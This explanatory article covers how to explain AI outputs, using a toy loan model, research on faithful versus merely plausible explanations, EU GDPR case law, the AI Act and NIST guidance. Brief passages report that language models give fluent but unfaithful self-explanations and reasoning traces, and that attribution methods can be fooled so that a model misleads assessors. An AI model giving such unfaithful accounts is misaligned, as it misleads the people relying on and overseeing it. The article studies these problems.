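# Explaining AI outputs: how much detail is enough, and how to test an explanation against what the model did

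## What it means to explain an AI output

An explanation of an AI output is an account of why an artificial intelligence system produced a particular result, such as why a bank's scoring model turned down a loan application or why a large language model (LLM, a system that generates text) answered a medical question the way it did. Engineers want explanations so they can debug their systems. People affected by a result want them so they can contest it or do better next time, and the law sometimes entitles them to one. The research field is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability, and authors often use the two terms interchangeably.

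An explanation of an AI output can be clear and sensible but still wrong. Readers usually cannot inspect the model, so they have little to judge the explanation by except how it sounds.

### A loan model small enough to read

Take an invented lender that scores each applicant on four yes-or-no facts and adds up the points.

| Fact | Points if true | This applicant | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
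| Steady job | +2 | yes | +2 |
| Long-standing customer | +1 | no | 0 |
| Missed payments | −3 | yes | −3 |
| Recent move | −2 | yes | −2 |
| Total | | | −3 |

The lender approves at a total of 1 or more. This applicant scores −3, so the lender refuses her.

The model also gives a graded version of the same output, a probability of approval. Write *s* for the score. The probability is the logistic function of *s* − 1, the logistic function being an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

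$$P(\text{approval}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-1)}}$$

At *s* = 1 the probability is exactly 50%, so approving at 1 point or more is the same rule as approving at a probability of 50% or more. The applicant's probability is about 1.8%. The probability is useful because it can change when the decision does not. If she had not moved recently, her score would be −1 and her probability about 12%, and the lender would still refuse.

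The toy model resembles credit models used in practice. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of the American credit-scoring company FICO, which described in a 2011 technical report how it trains credit models by logistic regression. These models also pass a weighted sum through the same curve, and FICO gave interpretability as a reason for choosing this method.

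### Three things called explanation

Someone who asks this lender for an explanation may want to know any of three things. If she wants to know how the model works in general, the points and the threshold are a complete answer, and it is the same for every applicant. If she wants to know why the model gave this output, the answer has to include what affected her own score. Her job added 2 points, her missed payments took off 3 and her move took off 2. If she wants to know why the lender acted on the output, the answer has to cover who set the threshold at 1, whether a loan officer could have overruled the model, and whether one looked at the output at all.

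An explanation of one output does not carry over to the next applicant. This applicant's steady job added 2 points but did not change the decision. For someone with a steady job and none of the other three facts, the same 2 points make the difference between approval and refusal. The effect is more extreme in an image classifier. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map of which pixels mattered.

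The lender's reasons for acting matter most when a person uses the model's output to make the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK. Its *What goes into an explanation?* asks organisations to explain how and why a person reached a judgement using the AI output, wherever that person had a meaningful part in the decision. The page is part of the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025.

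An experiment on the model can show that an explanation of its output is wrong, but checking the lender's account of its own conduct requires reading its policies and talking to its staff. The technical literature on testing explanations is therefore mostly about outputs.

### Why nobody can read a large network this way

Four yes-or-no facts make sixteen possible applicants, so a person can list them all by hand and find that the model approves four. This meets the strictest of Lipton's standards for a transparent model, which is that a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it applies, here the points) and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this property simulatability, but people who test explanations use the same word for how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. One of his looser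 standards is that each part of the model has a plain meaning on its own, as "minus 3 for missed payments" does.

A large neural network is also made of multiplications and additions, but it has too many parameters for a person to read, and reading them would not explain its output. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weights language model, with 671 billion parameters. Reading them at one per second would take over 21,000 years. Even then, the reader would not have an explanation, because a single parameter deep in a network has no label like "missed payments", and its effect on the output depends on all the later layers of calculation.

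How easily people can understand a model depends more on its size and labelling than on its type. A linear model with thousands of inputs is no easier to grasp as a whole than a modest neural network. Even a short linear model can mislead. Lipton gives the example of a flu-risk model in which the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether old age, infancy and weak immunity are also inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models meant to be readable, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them readable.

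### Four forms of explanation

Researchers have settled on roughly four kinds of explanation for models that nobody can read. A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. The last column of the lender's table is a feature attribution. For images and text, attributions usually appear as heat maps. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have produced a different output. For example, the applicant would have scored 2 and got her loan if she had no missed payments and no recent move.

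The other two kinds of explanation apply mainly to neural networks. The first is a language model's own account in words. An account given on request after the answer is a self-explanation, while the text that many models write before they answer is a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The second is an account of internal computation, which shows which parts of the network carried what information from the input to the output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this second kind is so complex that few non-specialists can use it.

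These forms of explanation overlap. When a user asks a language model for an edit to the input that would have changed its answer, the reply is both a self-explanation and a counterfactual. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests such replies by checking whether the edit changes the model's prediction.

### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her income was too low. This explanation is false because the model has no input for income, but she may well believe it, since lenders do care about income. Suppose the lender instead writes, "Had you not missed payments, we would have approved your loan." This explanation is better because missed payments counted against her more than anything else. But it is also false, because without them she would score 0, which is still a refusal. She would discover this only after clearing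 her arrears and applying again.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The field takes this distinction largely from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which complained that researchers kept conflating the two and traced "faithful" in this sense back to 1985. In their example of the harm, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may be worse off than with no explanation.

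An explanation can be faithful or plausible even if the output was wrong. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer is valuable because it exposes the mistake. Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis in technical language that impresses a layperson but doesn't fool a doctor.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly and still be unfaithful to how the model produced them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model that uses race could reproduce the first model's predictions fairly well. It would yield the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the first model does not use race.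 Rudin suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it approximated COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use only models that people can read, because a perfectly faithful explanation of a black box would have to equal the black box, so every real explanation is wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg start from much the same premise. An explanation is an approximation that leaves things out, and a critic who searches long enough will find an input where it fails. They conclude that we should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. They add that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" also need checking, since researchers had said this of attention weights (numbers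 inside a language model that appear to show which words it is using) and later work cast doubt on it. Rudin's advice looks sound for a lender choosing a scoring model, particularly as she reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. But it doesn't help someone who already has a language model's answer to explain, and who can only ask how faithful an explanation is.

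### Why a convincing explanation is no evidence

A reader who finds an explanation convincing has compared it with her own idea of how such a decision should be made, not with the model. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if she understood the model well enough to make that comparison, she would not need the explanation. The problem is worse with language models, because developers optimise them to give coherent and helpful replies, so they produce fluent justifications whether their answers are right or wrong.

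If a model is usually right, it probably relies on sensible things, so a sensible explanation of its output is more likely to be true than a silly one. But this inference depends on the model's accuracy, and the explanation itself adds no support. The inference also fails when the model is wrong, which is when people most want an explanation.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps meant to explain image classifications depend on what the classifier has learned. The paper replaced the classifiers' learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even though the network had lost everything it had learned. They also looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which has no access to any model. The maps from plain gradients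 and GradCAM did change, as they should. Someone looking only at the maps could not have told which methods reflected what the model had learned and which were picking out edges in the image.

Levy and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning traces. They deleted one earlier sentence from a trace, had the model rewrite a later sentence, and counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one if its meaning changed. Then they asked 80 people with degrees to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one that the later sentence depended on. The readers were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was correct only 40% of the time. Readers scored 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 21%, worse than guessing, on traces from Qwen3-32B. These results show that what readers infer from a trace can be a poor guide to what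 the model used. However, the problems were all school mathematics, and a sentence can change what a model writes next without changing its final answer.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) suggests that plausible explanations reliably persuade people. In the study, high-school graduates saw exam problems that were too hard for them, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. The group that saw only the answers accepted 57% of them, while the group that also saw an argument for each answer accepted 66%. Each group had only 25 people, though, and acceptance rose more for correct answers (from 61% to 75%) than for wrong ones (from about 53% to 58%, calculated from the paper's figures). Wrong answers made up the largest share of accepted answers in the group that saw no explanation.

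Explanations may carry some real information, and there is direct evidence that self-explanations do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models guess how a language model would behave, with and without its self-explanations. The explanations improved the guesses by 4 to 11 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong guesses. Finding this out required a test, since judging whether the explanations seemed reasonable could not have shown it. Tests also have limits. A model's process is not directly observable, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026).

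### The order of work

Explaining an AI output starts with establishing what the law, a contract or the organisation's own policy requires, and for whom. The recipient and purpose then determine how much detail to include. Testing comes after the wording, because different sentences need different tests. A lender can check "Missed payments counted most against you", a claim about relative weight, by comparing the points it assigned. To check "You would have been approved without them", it has to score the same application without the missed payments. If a sentence fails its test, it has to be rewritten and tested again. Once the sentences pass, the organisation can report the explanation, the tests behind it and any questions they left open.

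## What the GDPR requires an explanation to contain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, entitles people to an explanation of some AI outputs. The controller, which decides why and how to process the data, must give this explanation to the data subject, the person the data are about. Most AI outputs fall outside these rules. A language model's answer to a medical question, for instance, is usually not a decision about anybody. Refusing someone a phone contract can be such a decision, and the leading judgment on what an explanation must contain concerned a refused contract worth 10 euros a month.

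### Which decisions the rules cover

Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, which means automated evaluation of things like her economic situation, health or behaviour. One example comes very close to the invented lender of the previous section. It is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and it appears in recital 71. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not bind anyone by themselves.)

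Article 22 applies if the lender's software sends out the refusal by itself, but ordinarily not if a loan officer reads the file and sometimes overrules the score. According to guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators revised in 2018, the article still applies if the officer signs whatever the software proposes, and human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

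Article 22 allows a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

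The duties to inform her arise at different times.

| Provision | When it applies | What the controller owes her |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | When the controller collects data from her | Notice that it makes such decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and what the processing means for her |
| Article 14(2)(g) | When it gets her data from someone else, within a month at most | The same |
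| Article 15(1)(h) | When she asks, normally within a month | The same |
| Article 22(3) | When it decides about her on the basis of a contract or consent | Human intervention, a hearing for her point of view, a way to contest the decision |
| Recital 71 (not binding) | After the decision | The Article 22(3) safeguards, plus an explanation of the decision |

Articles 13, 14 and 15 require controllers to provide information about the logic of automated decisions, "at least" for those that Article 22 covers. A controller may explain other decisions too, but the case law so far concerns only Article 22 decisions.

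### When a score counts as the decision

Many lenders buy their scores from a credit agency. The applicant can then be left without an explanation from either company, because the agency can say that it only calculates the score and the lender decides, while the lender can say that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, told the applicant the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case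 had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

Suppose the toy lender bought its scores from an agency and refused everyone below 1 point. The agency would be making the decision and would owe the applicant the explanation. The agency's duty would be less clear if the lender weighed the score with other factors, because the Court set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

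### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22(3) lists human intervention, a chance to respond and a right to contest the decision. Recital 71 adds an explanation of the decision to that list. For years scholars argued about whether this difference meant that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation.

Goodman and Flaxman started the debate in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They claimed that the new law would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. A notice under Article 13 or 14 goes out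 before the controller has decided anything, so it can only explain the system in general, and Article 15 repeats the same wording. Only a recital mentions explaining a particular decision, and the legislators had left a binding version of it out of the final text.

Selbst and Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), arguing that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use her rights, including her right to contest the decision. They also doubted that general and particular explanations can be separated as neatly as Wachter and her co-authors supposed. They are right about the toy lender, since anyone who has the points table and knows her own four facts can work out why the lender refused her. The distinction matters much more for a large neural network, where a general description such as "The system considers your payment history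 and your income" may be true without explaining any of the reasons for her own refusal.

### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled most of what the GDPR requires an explanation to contain. In Austria, a mobile operator had refused to enter into or extend a contract with a customer, whom the court papers call CK, because an automated credit assessment found that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had carried out the assessment.

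CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the court found that this was not enough for her to understand her score. It held that the company at least owed her proper reasons for withholding the rest. The decision became final, but the company sent her nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declared itself satisfied and refused to act, so CK sued over the refusal.

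The information CK did have also contradicted the refusal. It included a score and showed her to have very good credit standing, whereas the profiling behind the refusal had classed her as not creditworthy.

The Vienna Administrative Court needed to know what exactly it should order the company to hand over, so it appointed an expert. The expert drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
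- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

With these four items CK could recalculate her score. The expert also wanted her to be able to check that the items were true, so he or she added a list of the scores that the same calculation rule had produced in the six months before and the six months after hers. This list would apparently have covered other people, since the Vienna court then asked how to protect third parties' data.

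The toy lender shows why the additional list matters. Suppose it sends the refused applicant a false points table, with −5 for missed payments and 0 for a recent move, instead of the true −3 and −2. She adds up her points and gets −3, the score the lender gave her, so the table looks right. But it would lead her to believe, wrongly, that she would have got the loan if she had not missed payments. She cannot detect the error from her own file, but she could from a list of other people's scores if any of them was −1. A steady job and missed payments add up to −1 under the true table, while no combination of facts does under the false one.

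The Vienna court thought the right of access would be worthless without such a check, because any controller could send out false information. It asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR guarantees people the means to verify what controllers tell them.

### What the Court required

The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK is entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The Court arrived at this phrase partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English text of Article 15 uses "logic", the Czech text uses a word for procedure, and the Polish text uses a word for principles. The Court treated these versions as complementary, and it read the translations of "meaningful" the same way. Some languages use a word closer to "useful" or "relevant" and others a word closer to "important", while the English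 and German words can also mean "easy to understand". An explanation therefore has to be both relevant and intelligible.

The Court's position was close to Selbst and Powles's in the academic dispute. It found a "genuine right to an explanation" that covers both how the mechanism works and the result it gave for the person concerned. The Court based this right on Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, and used recital 71 only to interpret it, so the argument that recitals are not binding is now much weaker. It recognised the right mainly because people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were still right that the GDPR's protection is narrow, since the ruling applies only to decisions within Article 22.

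Under the judgment, a controller cannot comply by simply handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the processing in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. This probably would not rule out the toy lender's points table, which has four rows and uses ordinary words, but it would rule out a bank sending a customer the parameters of a neural network.

Complexity also does not excuse a controller from explaining. A company that lets a language model reject job applicants without human involvement would have to tell them what the model actually applied to their data, however hard that is to find out. Passing on the model's stated reason without testing it would be risky, because that reason may be merely plausible, and "actually applied" requires a faithful explanation.

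The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary that does not bind the Court, adds that she must understand how the controller used them. For profiling like CK's, the Court also suggested in its judgment that it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not make this form compulsory, and it left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough for CK.

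The judgment also addresses the contradiction between the good score CK saw and the refusal she received. If the company never gave her the profile it produced for the phone operator, she can obtain that profile through her right of access. If the actual result differed from the one the company gave her, it has to explain the difference. "Equal weighting" might correctly describe the calculation behind the good score, but it would explain the refusal only if the same calculation had led to it.

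### What the Court did not grant

The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, or the longer list that the Vienna court had proposed, which included each input's origin and its influence on the rating. The table compares the expert's items with the judgment.

| What the expert wanted CK to have | What the Court ruled |
|---|---|
| The personal data used | She must be able to understand which data the controller used, and a separate part of Article 15 lets her obtain the data and check them |
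| The formula | A complex formula is not enough by itself, and the controller need not disclose the full algorithm |
| Her value for each factor | No specific ruling |
| The intervals for each value | No specific ruling, though telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough |
| Scores from six months either side | No general right to them, and a dispute over other people's data goes to the authority or court |

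A national court could still order some of these items if CK needed them to understand the decision. But the Court of Justice did not accept that information is meaningful only if the recipient can verify it herself. The law therefore requires a faithful explanation but gives the recipient little means of finding out whether she has received one. The refused applicant with the false points table, for example, has a concise and intelligible explanation that matches her score, and little means of finding out that it is false.

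A data protection authority or a court can check an explanation on CK's behalf. If the controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. Authorities can also demand any information they need to do their work, so if the controller has kept the records, an investigator could make the comparison that the expert wanted CK to be able to make.

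The Court of Justice of the EU did not say how accurate an explanation has to be. This hardly matters for a points table, but every short explanation of a neural network is an approximation, so the controller has to judge how closely it must match what was "actually applied". If an authority later disagreed, the controller's best evidence would be the result of testing the explanation against the model.

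### The fine on Uber

A good explanation does not make an unlawful decision lawful. The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in a case that involves both unlawful decisions and inadequate explanations. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, summarises the authority's decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026.

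Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and closed accounts permanently if the low reviews persisted. Drivers lost their Uber income while locked out. The complaints came from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

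The authority found that Uber had broken Article 22's ban on fully automated decisions and, separately, that it had not told drivers enough about its automated decision-making, as Article 13 requires. Better information would have prevented only the second finding. Even that finding differs from CK's complaint, because Article 13 covers what a company tells people when it collects their data, and CK was asking about a decision already made against her. The size of the fine is therefore a poor guide to what an inadequate individual explanation might cost. Uber has stopped the practices, according to the European Data Protection Board, and has appealed. No court has yet given a final ruling.

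### Pending changes to the GDPR

The European Commission wants to amend several of these provisions through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* dates the Commission's text to 19 November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the institutions can start negotiating once Parliament has settled its own position. Until they agree on a text and adopt it, the present GDPR and the 2025 judgment apply.

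Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions. The Commission proposed that the article instead state when a controller may make such decisions. A compromise draft that the presidency of the Council of the EU prepared in May 2026 restores the wording of a right. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the draft's recital 38 now specifies this right. The draft appears to keep the Commission's proposal that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for a lender to justify automating its refusals. The lender would still have to explain as much as before, because the draft also keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, on which the Court based its reasoning.

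The May draft changes the rules on access requests by amending Article 12, not Article 15. Article 12 lets a controller charge for or refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission wanted this to cover people who abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data. A controller might have used such a clause against someone like CK by arguing that she really wanted a phone contract. The counterargument is that contesting an automated decision is itself a right under the GDPR. The Council's version makes the controller's argument harder, because the controller has to demonstrate "an abusive intention". Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests with the sole aim of harming the controller.

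The package would also exempt some low-risk businesses, such as a craftsman dealing with his clients, from giving the notices that Article 13 requires. In the May draft, the exemption does not cover controllers that make automated decisions under Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) in March about the first Council compromise. It welcomed the removal of several of the changes it considered most dangerous, but still wanted the EU to reject the whole package.

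### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, also contains a right to explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes those effects harm her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

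Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer considered the score and then made his own decision. The GDPR right may not cover that applicant. Article 86 covers the lender's reasons for the decision as well as the model's output, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The AI part of the Omnibus, unlike the GDPR part, is already law. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* says it was adopted on 29 June 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that it postpones high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to August 2028. Article 86 is in the Act's section on remedies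 and is not one of those duties, so its original date appears to stand. However, the right applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and the Commission's proposal also postponed the rules for classifying systems. Until December 2027, an applicant whose refusal was fully automated has a safer claim under the GDPR.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that generally allow significant automated decisions. People must receive information about these decisions and be able to respond, obtain human intervention and contest them. The Act keeps stricter limits for sensitive data. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

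## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks for

The GDPR requires a controller to explain what it actually applied to someone's data, but does not specify how to check that the explanation is true. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary but gives more guidance on checking. It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Congress told NIST to develop such a framework in a 2020 law on AI, according to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023, according to the project's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

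NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is meant for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. If the toy lender adopted the framework, Govern would cover who at the company is responsible for the explanations it sends out. The lender would record under Map what the scoring model is for and whom it affects, including refused applicants, though the framework gives them no rights. It would test the model and its explanations under Measure, and decide under Manage what to do about any failures.

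### What happened, how and why

NIST distinguishes explainability from interpretability, though researchers often use the terms interchangeably. Section 3.5 of the framework, part of NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability as the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. Transparency, defined in the preceding section, is the extent to which people can get information about the system and its outputs.

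| Term | Question | The toy lender's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What happened? | The model scored the application at −3, and the lender refused it |
| Explainability | How did the system reach the decision? | It added up points for four facts and approved only totals of 1 or more |
| Interpretability | Why this decision, and what does it mean to the user? | Missed payments and a recent move cost her 5 points, her job earned only 2, and the lender treats a score that low as too risky |

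The lender's own reasons, such as why it set the threshold at 1, belong under transparency, where NIST includes who decided to deploy and use the system and how they decided.

The distinction between "how" and "why" matters mainly for neural networks, as does the distinction between general and particular explanations in the GDPR dispute. An engineer may be able to trace part of a network's calculation but not tell a patient what the result means for her, and a doctor may be given a reason in plain words when nobody knows whether it matches the calculation.

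Section 3.5 advises organisations to fit their descriptions to "the user's role, knowledge, and skill level". Jonathon Phillips, a NIST engineer, gave the reason in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020), saying that an explanation that satisfies an engineer might not work for someone with a different background.

The section advises organisations to address risks to interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction, but it doesn't say that the description has to be true. It also states the assumption that people perceive a risk when they cannot make sense of an output. A false but convincing explanation would reduce the perceived risk without changing the actual risk.

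### Four principles, one of them faithfulness

For the missing requirement, section 3.5 refers readers to an earlier report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also known as NISTIR 8312. In it, NIST (2021) proposed four principles for explainable AI systems:

- **Explanation:** the system delivers evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes.
- **Meaningful:** individual users can understand the explanations.
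- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanations correctly reflect the system's process for generating the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The letter that attributes the decision to the applicant's income meets the first two principles, because it gives a reason and she can understand it. It fails the third, explanation accuracy, because the model has no input for income. Explanation accuracy is the same requirement as faithfulness, and it is very close to the Court of Justice's requirement to explain what the controller "actually applied".

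Knowledge limits cover a different kind of failure. Suppose an applicant has just arrived from abroad, and the lender cannot see her payment history. The model takes off no points because it has no record of missed payments. An explanation that reports this is faithful to the model, but the score rests on missing information, and the lender should not have used the model to score her.

In the draft of the report, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) argued that different users need different types of explanation. They also assessed how well explanations given by people follow the same four principles. This is a sensible baseline, because a loan officer's account of why he refused someone can be as plausible, and as wrong, as a model's.

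### The Playbook entry for MEASURE 2.9

NIST's companion to the framework, the Playbook, lists suggested actions for each item. MEASURE 2.9, the item on explanations, calls for a model that is "explained, validated, and documented" and for people to interpret its output in context. Its entry in NIST's *Measure* lists eleven suggested actions.

One of NIST's suggestions is to use models that people can read, such as decision trees and rule-based models, whenever possible. This is close to the advice in Rudin's paper, which is on the entry's reading list. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST warns that organisations may have to trade predictive accuracy against interpretability, and it leaves them to justify the balance they choose. Rudin's results with a three-rule model suggest that a lender should check whether it faces that trade-off before accepting a less readable model.

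In two of the actions, NIST asks for tests of how well an explanation fits the system, because explanations "may not accurately summarize complex systems". The properties to test include fidelity, consistency, robustness and resistance to manipulation, and NIST distinguishes local from global fidelity. The entry doesn't define any of these terms or explain how to measure them.

Fidelity usually means how often an explanation, treated as a rule, gives the same output as the model. Suppose the toy lender tells its staff, "We refuse anyone with missed payments and approve everyone else." This rule matches the model for twelve of the sixteen possible applicants. The other four have no missed payments, but the model refuses them. If each of the sixteen counts equally, the rule's global fidelity is 75%.

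Local fidelity concerns cases close to a particular one, here the refused applicant and four variants of her that each differ in a single fact. The rule is right about her and three of the variants, or 80% of the cases. It is wrong about the variant without missed payments, who would score 0 and still be refused. The rule therefore does fairly well on both measures but misleads the applicant about her missed payments, the fact she is most likely to act on.

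An explanation can match a model's outputs without reflecting how the model produced them, as in Rudin's example of race and rearrest. Even 100% agreement with those outputs would therefore not be enough to satisfy NIST's principle of explanation accuracy.

Consistency and robustness are weaker evidence still. An explanation method is consistent, roughly, if it treats similar cases alike, and robust if a trivial change to the input does not overturn the explanation. A lender that blamed every refusal on income would pass both tests, even if income was not the real reason. Failing them is more informative, because it gives the lender a reason to recheck its explanation method.

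Manipulation is a concern when a model's developer benefits from an innocent-looking explanation. The entry's reading list includes *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020), which describes attacks on two widely used feature attribution methods. An outside assessor who relies on such a method needs to know whether the developer could have designed the model to make it produce a misleading explanation.

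### Asking people whether an explanation is accurate

NIST also suggests testing explanations before deployment by asking end users, people who work with the system and people it may affect whether the explanations are "accurate, clear, and understandable". Applicants can judge whether a letter is clear, but they usually don't know the model well enough to judge whether the letter is accurate.

The suggestion still has some value, because some participants in the trial know more than others. The lender's developer would notice that the model has no input for income, and an applicant might point out that the form never asked about it. But participants' impressions are poor evidence of accuracy. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020), from the reading list, also warns that subjective measures can mislead.

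### What to write down

The entry asks organisations to document the type of model, its data features, its training algorithms, its decision thresholds, the data used to train and evaluate it, and its proposed uses. It also lists questions for them to answer in their documentation, including what level of explainability the system's purpose requires and how often to check that the system is still accurate, unbiased and explainable.

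The second question matters because a true explanation can become false when the model changes. If the toy lender raised its threshold from 1 to 2, it would start refusing long-standing customers with none of the other three facts, and a leaflet telling them that their loyalty was enough would be wrong. NIST suggests testing for changes in a model over time, particularly if the model adjusts itself to new data.

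Two other items under Measure also help with explanations. One calls for regular assessments by independent assessors, or by internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. The person who wrote the lender's refusal letters should not be the only one to test them. The other item calls on organisations to document any risk or characteristic they will not or cannot measure. For example, a bank that uses a language model through another company's service may be unable to examine the model's internal computation. It would then record that it had not tested its explanations against that computation, and why.

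### No pass mark

NIST does not set a numerical standard for explanations. The framework leaves the choice of metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgment, and the Playbook entry lists properties without giving a figure for any of them.

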